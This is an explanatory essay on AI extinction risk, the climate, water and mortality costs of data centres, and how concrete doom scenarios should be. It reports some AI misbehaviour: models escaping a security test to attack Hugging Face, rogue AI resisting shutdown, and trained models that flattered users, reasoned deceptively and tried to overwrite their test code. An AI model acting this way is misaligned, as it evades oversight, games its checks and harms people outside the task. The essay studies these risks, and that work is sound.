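RAND's researchers asked what an AI could do if it set out to kill everyone. Six philosophers and computer scientists are more worried about what AI companies are already doing. Their paper, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026), argues that the race to build AGI could help push the climate past a point of no return. In this scenario, companies do the damage by burning gas and coal to power data centres, and no AI has to be misaligned or even very clever.

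### The argument that scaling is the larger threat

Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be "minuscule", because the case for a higher one rests on a "baseless" expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI. They are responding to a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who predict that AI research will run without people by 2028 and soon lead to superhuman AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress also depends on hardware, data and model design, any of which could hold it up, and that it might need discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They also question whether machines could work out how to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how.

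Hattiangadi and colleagues are equally unimpressed by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When tasks seemed impossible, the models broke into real software outside the test. Hattiangadi and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means doing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, and point out that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner does it. They hold OpenAI fully responsible for the incident.

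Data centres need power now, and low-carbon power takes time to build, so fossil fuels will probably meet most of the extra demand. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. They write that the world must cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that AGI is unlikely to arrive in time to help. Elsayed-Ali (2025) adds that even if AGI arrived early and made fusion work, political obstacles to the energy transition would remain. Many of the technologies for reaching net zero already exist, but conflicting interests are holding them back.

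If nobody can say what it would take to build AGI, nobody can say that it is far off either, so the argument supports wide uncertainty about the date, not a minuscule probability. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, is also some evidence that machines can help to build better machines. The question of blame makes little difference to the resource-conflict scenarios, because a much more capable system that kept going until it found a way round every obstacle could be dangerous even if it had no intentions in the human sense.

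### Present and projected emissions

In their climate argument, Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. But the IEA's 3% is the projected share of global electricity used by all data centres, not just for AI. That is closer to 0.8% of all the energy people use.

Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when the IEA published its first large study of AI, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Global emissions were 41.6 billion tonnes in 2024, so data centres accounted for about 0.4%. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. If the power was no cleaner than before, their emissions reached about 210 million tonnes.

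The forecasts have since risen. In 2025 the IEA expected emissions from powering data centres to reach 300 million tonnes in 2035, and in 2026 it raised this to around 350 million, or about 2% of emissions from the world's power stations. A less cautious projection in slides by the IEA (2025) reaches 500 million. The total depends partly on where companies build. Kitson reports that renewables should supply around 70% of data centres' electricity in the European Union by 2030, a far larger share than in the United States or China.

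Data centres emit too little, on any of these figures, to determine the world's climate. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article, that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. If data centre emissions rise steadily from 210 to 350 million tonnes a year, they will total about 2.8 billion tonnes over the ten years to 2035. The world now emits that much in 25 days, so data centres would make it reach any given temperature less than a month sooner.

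Data centres' emissions are unlikely to push the climate past a tipping point, beyond which an ice sheet or a forest keeps shrinking even if warming stops. Hattiangadi and colleagues could reply that a small push matters if the climate is already close to one, but 2.8 billion tonnes of emissions would warm the planet by only about 0.0013°C. If a tipping point were equally likely to lie anywhere in the next degree of warming, the chance of it lying within that 0.0013°C would be about one in 800. Even then, data centres would make the difference only if warming would otherwise have stopped just short of the tipping point.

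The indirect effects could be larger. Nelder (2026), in *NN#3*, complains that Americans have almost stopped discussing how to clean up the grid. Utilities used to defend their fossil fuel plants in planning hearings, where consumer advocates could propose renewables instead. Now, Nelder writes, data centres win approval without those hearings, on vague claims of an emergency. If the world were about to start cutting its emissions by 2% a year and the rush to power AI delayed this by one year, the delay would add about 830 million tonnes of emissions in the first year alone, four times what data centres emit themselves. Nobody has shown that AI is causing a delay on that scale, but delaying emissions cuts is a more plausible way for it to damage the climate than its own emissions.

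### Water, farmland and local heat

Estimates of data centres' water use differ so widely that they are hard to compare. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity used nearly 800 billion more. The IEA's 2025 estimate for data centres worldwide, including the power plants that supply them, was about 560 billion litres. The laboratory's figure is probably higher because it includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and most of that evaporation would happen without data centres. For 2030, the IEA projected about 1.2 trillion litres and the United Nations University 9.3 trillion.

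Some writers also confuse the water that a site or power plant withdraws with the water it uses up. Lehuedé (2024), in *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a forecast that AI would need 4.1 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, half as much as the United Kingdom does. The forecast was for withdrawals, and power plants return most of what they withdraw to rivers and lakes. The same forecasters expected only about a tenth as much to evaporate. Vote Earth Now's *Is the AI juice worth the carbon squeeze?* gives 1.7 trillion gallons, close to the top of the forecast range, simply as "freshwater demand".

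Even 9.3 trillion litres would be only about 0.2% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year, but the shortages are local. In the month before OpenAI finished GPT-4, data centres used 6% of one district's water, according to Energy Humanities. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that in February 2026 people protested against the industry's water use in Johor, a Malaysian state with a large cluster of data centres.

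Lehuedé describes an earlier dispute in Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago in Chile. Residents read Google's environmental report and found that its planned data centre would use 169 litres of water a second in an area already short of rain. At 50 litres per person per day, that would supply about 290,000 people. The residents had no technical training, but they organised against the project. The ordinary constraints worked in this case, as a Chilean court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024 and Google said it would redesign the site to use air cooling.

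Farmland losses are small too. Even if the whole land footprint that the United Nations University projects for 2030 were cropland, it would be less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. That land could grow enough wheat to feed about 20 million people, so losing it could hurt a region, but farmers elsewhere could make up for the lost harvest.

Data centres may also warm the land around them. *The Data Heat Island Effect* (Marinoni et al., 2026) used satellite data to compare temperatures before and after AI data centres opened, and found that the surrounding land warmed by about 2°C on average. The satellites measured the temperature of the ground, not the air, and replacing a field with roofs and car parks would raise it even if the computers never ran. The heat from the computers has a smaller effect. If a 900 MW campus 2.2 kilometres wide warmed the lowest 100 metres of air in a breeze of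 5 metres a second, that air would leave the site about 0.7°C warmer. That could make a heatwave more dangerous for the nearest neighbours, but the effect would fade with distance as the warm air mixed with the air around it.

### An estimate of deaths

*The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), by the economist Daniel Bressler, gives a central estimate of one death between 2020 and 2100 for every extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. At that rate, the 180 million tonnes from a single year of data centre emissions would cause about 41,000 deaths over the rest of the century.

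That figure assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100. If warming is 2.4°C, close to the lowest the IEA now expects, each tonne causes roughly half as many deaths. The table gives both estimates.

| One year's emissions from data centres | Deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C | Deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 2.4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million tonnes (2024) | 41,000 | 20,000 |
| 210 million tonnes (2025, estimated) | 47,000 | 24,000 |
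| 350 million tonnes (IEA projection for 2035) | 79,000 | 39,000 |
| 500 million tonnes (higher projection for 2035) | 113,000 | 56,000 |

The true number could be well outside this range. Bressler's high estimate is three times his central one, which would mean about 122,000 deaths from the 2024 emissions. His low estimate is negative, because warmer winters might save more people than hotter summers kill. He counts only deaths from temperature, so deaths from floods, failed harvests and wars would add to the total. A forecast to 2100 also depends on a guess about how many people will have air conditioning.

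Bressler's rate measures the effect of a small addition to global emissions. Applying it to the 41.6 billion tonnes the world emits each year would give 9.4 million deaths per year of emissions. Nine years of emissions would then cause more deaths than the 83 million he predicts for the entire century. The rate is therefore suitable for data centres at their present size, but would be misleading for a build-out hundreds of times larger.

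Air pollution kills people sooner and closer to the power plant. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that pollution from European power plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and about 3 from gas. Coal supplies about 30% of data centres' electricity, The Star reports, and gas roughly a quarter. At 2025 consumption, those rates and shares imply about 4,000 deaths a year. Modern filters would lower this estimate, and the dense population around many Asian coal plants would raise it.

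*The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, estimated that US data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030. The IEA expects US data centres to use 426 TWh that year, which implies about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, similar to the European figure for gas.

Running the world's data centres for a year probably causes tens of thousands of deaths, most of them decades later. The AI sites that Epoch AI tracks use roughly a quarter of data centres' electricity, which suggests about 5,000 to 12,000 deaths from carbon and 1,000 from air pollution. These deaths are spread over many countries and decades, and nobody will be able to say which ones data centres caused.

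### How much growth would threaten civilisation

If an extra degree of warming, on top of the 2.4°C already expected, would count as harm to civilisation, data centres would have to emit about 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide to cause it. Over 25 years, that would average 89 billion tonnes a year, more than twice what the whole world emits now. If their electricity got no cleaner, they would use about 205,000 TWh a year, 420 times what they used in 2025 and seven times the world's electricity use.

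That is nearly nine doublings, which would take almost 40 years at the 2025 growth rate of 17%. Data centres would then have to stay at that level for another 25 years. In the highest of the IEA's four cases, they use 1,637 TWh in 2035, only 3.4 times as much as in 2025. To grow much beyond that, companies would have to outbid everyone else for fuel and would need customers who could still pay.

Carbon emissions would make the climate dangerous much sooner than waste heat, which becomes a planetary problem only after about 15 doublings. A robot economy that ran on coal and gas could do great damage long before it ran short of land. Human companies would need several decades of growth without cleaner power to do that much damage, and Hattiangadi and colleagues give no reason to expect this. They call climate change an existential risk in its own right. Even if they are right, data centres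 currently contribute little to it, and fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis better than a scenario in which they are the main cause.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever tech executives believe, warning of extinction lets them avoid dealing with the damage AI is already doing. This political argument doesn't depend on a climate catastrophe. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all joined calls to slow AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also notes that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

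Lehuedé makes a related complaint on behalf of the Chilean activists. He argues that when researchers and companies decide that hypothetical rogue AI is the most urgent problem, they also decide whose survival counts, and that people whose wells may run dry have different priorities from those working in a Californian laboratory. Lehuedé also blames AI for lithium mining in the Atacama Desert, which uses scarce water, but acknowledges that electric cars account for most of the demand for lithium.

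The motive behind a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from immediate harms, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show how lawmakers divide their time or whether a company can use a distant danger to avoid questions about its gas turbines, so part of Lennard's charge remains open.

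Hattiangadi and colleagues' ranking of the two dangers also depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which they dismiss. At Bressler's central rate, data centre emissions over the ten years to 2035 would cause about 630,000 deaths, the same expected toll as a 1 in 13,000 chance of killing eight billion people. Unless the build-out grows far beyond the IEA's projections or slows the energy transition, its emissions are the larger threat only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 13,000. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may well put it lower, but many forecasters put it at 1% or more.

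In the July 2026 essay *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo blames both the environmental harm from data centres and the threat from superintelligence on the pursuit of growth for its own sake. Rollo works for a group that campaigns against endless economic growth. People and their livestock now make up 95% of the weight of all mammals on Earth. People rarely set out to wipe out other species, but they took the land and materials those species lived on. Rollo expects that a superintelligence could similarly push people "to the margins" in its search for energy and materials, and calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania".

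The comparison explains well how displacement can happen without hatred, but it explains extinction less well, because many wild mammals survive at the margins. It also depends on the superintelligence that Hattiangadi and colleagues consider fanciful. Kirsten Stade, a reader, commented that she had once hoped a shortage of cheap energy would stop the data centres, but now expects technology companies to get the first share of whatever energy is left. If she is right, people could suffer from scarce energy even if limits to growth prevented anything like a Dyson shell.

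### Savings elsewhere, and worrying about both

Data centres might also prevent more emissions than they cause. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of what the world consumes. At average emissions per unit of energy, that would avoid roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times what data centres are likely to emit. *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (Heatmap, 2026), written by an investor, supports this view.

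These savings are possible rather than expected. Energy companies told the IEA that they lack staff with the digital skills to use AI, and the IEA warns of rebound effects, for example if people switch from trains to self-driving cars. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel the savings entirely. AI can also help companies find and pump more oil. Ball (2026), in *Big Tech AI & Big Oil Fueling Climate Impacts*, thinks this could harm the climate far more than AI helps it.

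Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, considers AI a bigger priority than climate change because it is developing faster than laws can adapt, but adds that "Both deserve serious attention." A LessWrong post, *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, argues that AGI is likely to arrive much sooner than the worst effects of climate change, based on a forecast with a median of 2033 for AGI and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2045.

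Both worries can lead to a limit on new data centres, which would reduce emissions and could also slow the development of dangerous AI. Other measures would address only one of them. Running data centres entirely on new solar and nuclear power would remove most of the harm that Hattiangadi and colleagues fear, but it would not address the risk from a misaligned superintelligence. A safety test that stopped a dangerous model from leaving the laboratory would not protect people who live downwind of the laboratory's gas turbines from pollution.

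## How concrete the stories should be

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people in his field "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Within days the post had more than 100 million views, and journalists were asking exactly how AI would kill everyone. Coxon admitted that he needed to "work on" his answer and wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

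People who worry about AI disagree about how concrete their catastrophe stories should be. A detailed story gives critics something to check, but some of its details will almost certainly be wrong. Readers may dismiss the whole danger because of one mistake, or believe the story only because it is vivid.

### The warning and the answers

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

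In posts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he did predict that the coming systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Those predictions describe the start of a catastrophe scenario, but not how it would lead to people's deaths.

His colleagues were no more specific about the cause of death. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In the same exchange, which NDTV also covered, he said that present models pose little risk and that he fears a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk"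 of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

Journalists tried to supply the missing scenarios. The Associated Press published a list on 23 September, which Claims Journal reprinted as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). It included nuclear winter, biological weapons, a misaligned AI that finds people in its way, and AI agents taking over the internet. Much of this falls short of extinction by AI. For biological weapons, the article relied on a RAND report in which humans would plan and carry out the attack. For the internet takeover, it cited Dario Amodei's warning of billions of dollars in damage.

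Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* said that people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or that a rogue AI could copy itself, resist being shut down and cripple infrastructure with cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* listed pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News that people in the industry say AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

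Land hardly came up in these answers. The Associated Press came closest with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, ranked possible causes by plausibility, starting with an engineered disease, then nuclear war. Making the planet unlivable came last, after killer robots and self-copying nanomachines. He also compared humanity to an anthill that people pave over to build a road.

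Coxon's date helps explain why land was missing. Even if data centres doubled their electricity use every year, solar farms to power them would not cover a tenth of the world's cropland until about 2033. Anyone who expects extinction by 2030 must therefore expect a faster cause. A date can rule out whole types of scenario, even when the person who gives it doesn't say which ones are left.

Data centres entered the debate in two other ways. Lennard raised them as a harm already happening. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggested that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message. In one survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. People who already distrusted the industry over their bills may have been more willing to believe it would kill them, although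 no survey Lichtenberg cites tested this.

The complaint about missing details is older than Coxon's post. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A New York Times article in the Oman Observer called such warnings "notably light on details", and The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* called the statement "foreboding, but also vague".

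### What detail is good for

Putting numbers into a story is the quickest way to find its weak steps. Critch's 2021 story ended with farmland, drinking water and oxygen all running out. Arithmetic showed that farmland is far easier to exhaust than oxygen, a difference that the phrase "firms exhaust resources that humans need" would have hidden.

Detail can also show people where to intervene. In 2025, Timothy Dubber and the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote a paper about autonomous AI agents that armed forces build for cyberattacks. They explained why such agents could disable the systems that people depend on, and why governments might build them anyway. Because the threat was specific, they could propose specific remedies, including political agreements, defensive AI and backup equipment that works without computer networks.

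The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tried to do the same for Coxon's warning. He argued that the frightening systems are a narrow class of agents with four properties:

- They have powerful hacking tools.
- The language model that directs them has had its guardrails removed.
- Few safety checks limit what they can do.
- They run for long periods without supervision.

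Newport wants companies to stop making such agents more powerful, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue. The proposal is clear, but it may address a different danger from the one Hubinger described. Hubinger fears a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet and might not need the tools on Newport's list, whereas Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. A specific account can lead people to the wrong remedy if it leaves out the part of the threat that prompted the warning.

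Some details make little difference to what people should do. When critics say that a few people would survive in the Amazon or in ruined cities, Goedecke replies that the right policy is the same whether AI would kill 99% of humanity or all of it. That is mostly true of measures to prevent a disaster, but less true of food stores, remote shelters and plans for rebuilding, which are much more useful if some people are likely to survive.

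Dates and quantities also let readers check a story against events, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. But readers can check only the early steps soon enough to act on what they find.

A story may also move people whom an abstract argument would not. Two films moved Ronald Reagan in 1983, though neither was an accurate forecast. In June he watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and he asked his most senior general whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

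Coxon's post shows that a warning can spread without such a story. Lichtenberg compared it with a similar post by Jan Leike about his resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. These numbers don't measure how many people changed their minds. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. A more detailed story might have helped with that if it had included something people could stop.

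### Why so few people write them

Somebody asked Christiano in 2021 why there were so few concrete accounts of how AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. He guessed that writers hold back because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and that it is demoralising when readers with the right background spot the mistakes and some use them to attack the writer's whole view. He also suggested that good stories take a long time to write and that it isn't obvious what anyone should do with them. He added that many people interested in the distant future expect AI to advance so suddenly that there is less of a story to tell.

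Several of these reasons apply especially to stories about land and energy. Writing a good one takes some knowledge of solar power, crop yields, construction, international law and AI, and an expert in any of those subjects can find an error. So authors describe in detail the part they know best, usually the software, and hurry through the rest. This may be why Kaveh found so little detail about the killing.

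### The chess analogy

People who leave out the details most often defend doing so with a chess analogy, which Kaveh says doesn't carry over to the physical world. You can be almost certain that Magnus Carlsen would beat you, even though you can't predict his moves. If you could, you would play as well as he does. They argue that, in the same way, we don't need to know exactly how a superintelligence would win to expect that it would.

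The chess analogy is right that failing to imagine an attack is weak evidence of safety. But we can confidently predict who will win at chess because players have ratings based on their past games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points. No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and superintelligences. Chess players also start with equal forces and the same legal moves. Carlsen would lose to an ordinary club player if he had to start with only a king and pawns, and an AI might start with no factories or robots of its own.

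Defenders can reply that a superintelligence would find ways to get the missing pieces, for example by paying or deceiving people. That may be true, but it depends on particular abilities and obstacles, so evidence about robots, money and human gullibility is relevant. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A superintelligence in that sense is good at overcoming obstacles by definition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world. On their view, a system could reason brilliantly and still have little power, because people decide what it may control.

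The chess analogy also assumes that both sides are trying to beat each other. Magnus Carlsen wants to win, but it takes a separate argument to show that an AI would want people's land or their deaths. Carlsen also has to obey the rules, so people who can't guess his next move still know that he won't move a rook diagonally. Physical limits constrain an AI in a similar way. People can calculate how much land a superintelligence's solar panels would need, or how much its waste heat would warm the planet, without understanding its plans. The analogy is therefore a better reason for leaving out an AI's strategy than for leaving out the land, heat and materials that the strategy requires.

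### One story or many

A second defence concerns what happens after a critic finds a mistake in a story. Asked for an example, a writer suggests nanomachines, and the critic explains why they won't work. The writer replies that the critic has missed the point because an AI could use something else. Both end up annoyed, the critic because they have refuted the only story offered, and the writer because their reasons for believing in the danger never depended on nanomachines.

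Simple probabilities show why each of them has a point. If a story has seven steps at 80% each, the chance of the whole story is

0.8⁷ ≈ 21%.

Now suppose that there are twenty different routes to the same disaster. Each has only a 2% chance, and they are independent, meaning that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

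On these assumptions, refuting one of the twenty routes would lower the total only from 33% to 32%, so the writer is right not to be swayed by it.

But independence is doubtful because the routes share so many steps. Whether an AI uses disease, heat or famine, it first has to exist, have goals that conflict with human survival and escape human control. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of such an AI, and that if it exists, each route has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is now

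0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 10%.

Adding a hundred more routes would hardly change this figure, because it cannot exceed the 10% chance that the AI exists. Refuting one route would hardly change it either, but showing that the AI is half as likely as thought would halve it. A critic who wants to show that the risk is small should therefore attack a step that many stories share. A writer who says that "there are many other ways" should check whether those ways depend on the step the critic refuted.

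A shared cause has the opposite effect on a chain of steps. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very powerful or only moderately powerful, and each of the seven steps has a 95% chance in the first case and a 65% chance in the second. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of the whole chain is about 37% instead of 21%. Critics who estimate the steps separately and then multiply them can make a story seem less likely than it is.

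| Calculation | Steps or routes independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, each 80% likely on average | 21% | 37% |
| Twenty routes, each 2% likely overall | 33% | 10% |

The table shows how much an answer depends on whether steps and routes share a cause. People who argue about a single story seldom discuss this. All the inputs are invented, so neither column is an estimate of the danger from AI.

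### Why detail persuades

An added detail never makes a story more probable, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983 and found it even among professional forecasters.

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.) The second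 event can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires a suspension of relations. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

In an experiment in the same paper, students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%. Other students put the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%. Stories about data centres have the same structure. Adding a cause to "billions of people starve", as in "AI companies outbid farmers for land, food prices rise and billions of people starve", may make the story more believable to a reader, although it then describes only some of the futures in which billions starve.

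Simply imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found a limit to this effect in 1985. They told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Doing so made students think they were more likely to catch the disease when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

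Results about elections and invented diseases may not apply fully to human extinction. If they do, solar panels on a wheat field may persuade readers more than a Dyson shell only because people have seen solar panels. Coxon may also have lost some readers because they tried and failed to imagine the end of humanity.

Repetition adds to the problem. Lichtenberg discusses what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who have seen a story doesn't show whether it is true.

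Listing many routes to extinction instead of telling one story can introduce a related bias. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. But separate estimates also raised the total for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. Naming twenty ways for AI to kill everyone may likewise make that outcome seem more likely than just saying "AI kills everyone", whatever the real risk.

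These mistakes are easier to avoid when people think about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of respondents what *percentage* of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second, narrower category. When the researchers asked *how many of 100 men* fell into each category, only 25% made the mistake. A scenario writer could similarly ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and estimate in how many of them AI companies come to dominate the economy. Readers would then estimate in how many of those futures the companies take most of the farmland, and in how many of those governments let people starve, so the number could not rise as the scenario became more detailed.

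### Details that are dangerous to publish

In 2011, Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Because of this risk, some people who think AI could kill everyone decline to explain how. They don't want terrorists to read about the methods they consider most plausible.

The risk of misuse is a serious objection to publishing detailed instructions. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's systems had blocked a request for help with research on mutations that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research could help somebody develop vaccines or build a weapon, and a scenario that described it closely would have the same problem. However, writers can usually explain a danger without giving instructions. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that their drug-design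 software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. They published the warning and the numbers but kept the molecules secret.

Stories about infrastructure contain much less that needs to be kept secret than stories about disease. The most sensitive details of a disease scenario have to stay among a few specialists, and everyone else must trust their judgement. A terrorist learns nothing useful from the yield of a solar farm or the price of wheat, and nobody could secretly cover a country with solar panels. An author can therefore publish every step of a displacement scenario and invite economists and engineers to criticise it.

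Critics can find the errors in a story about farmland because the numbers are public, but they can't do the same for a story about a deadly disease whose design nobody will describe. This could distort the public debate by making the disease story look stronger only because fewer people have been able to test it. Specialists could partly remedy this by examining the dangerous steps in private and publishing their conclusions, including how confident they are and which obstacles they considered.

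### Stories that AI models learn from

AI companies train language models on huge collections of text, including stories about AI that deceives and kills people. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2025 that this could produce "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many stories in which AI systems betray their makers might learn that AI systems behave this way. If so, each detailed story of an AI takeover would make a real takeover slightly more likely.

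Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, tested part of this idea in January 2025. They generated two sets of documents about reward hacking, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to it and the other describing Claude as resistant. None of the documents demonstrated how to do it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned deceptively more often and occasionally tried to overwrite the code that was testing them. The most serious of these behaviours disappeared after the researchers gave the models training similar to what a commercial product receives.

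In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that contained different amounts of discussion about AI behaving well or badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were then given situations in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose the misaligned action more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

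These are good experiments because the researchers changed the text and measured what happened. They show that what people write about AI can influence how a model behaves, but not that a particular scenario does much harm. A 20,000-word story would make up only about two parts in a billion of a ten-trillion-word training set, and the researchers added a far larger share. Even 10,000 articles of the same length about the story would bring the total to only 20 parts in a million. The small models were also answering questions about imagined situations, not running companies or power stations.

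AI companies can deal with this problem more easily than writers. A company can filter stories about murderous AI out of its training data, or add many documents about AI that behaves well, which had a large effect in the experiment. Writers can help by adding a code to their pages that marks them for exclusion from training data, though this works only if companies check for it. If every writer stayed silent, people would lose the chance to criticise the scenarios, and models would still learn from decades of science fiction.

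### Being specific without betting on one story

Writing several scenarios side by side makes it harder to mistake one of them for a prediction. Some evidence suggests that this also helps people to judge. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained why one outcome might happen came to think it more likely, but that also explaining a second plausible outcome reduced this effect, even when the second was not the opposite of the first.

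Comparing the scenarios also shows what they have in common. In *AI 2027* people die from biological weapons and drones, in Critch and Tsimerman's story they die mainly from starvation, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the planet overheats. All three depend on machines that keep running without human maintainers, one of RAND's four requirements, so progress towards such machines is worth watching whichever story seems most believable. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same first half, so comparing them reveals less about its early assumptions than comparing it with a story by someone who disagrees with its authors would.

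Another approach is to state a probability for each step. A single figure for p(doom) hides too much, since Axios found that some people mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed a more informative way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave estimates for events before 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

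| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
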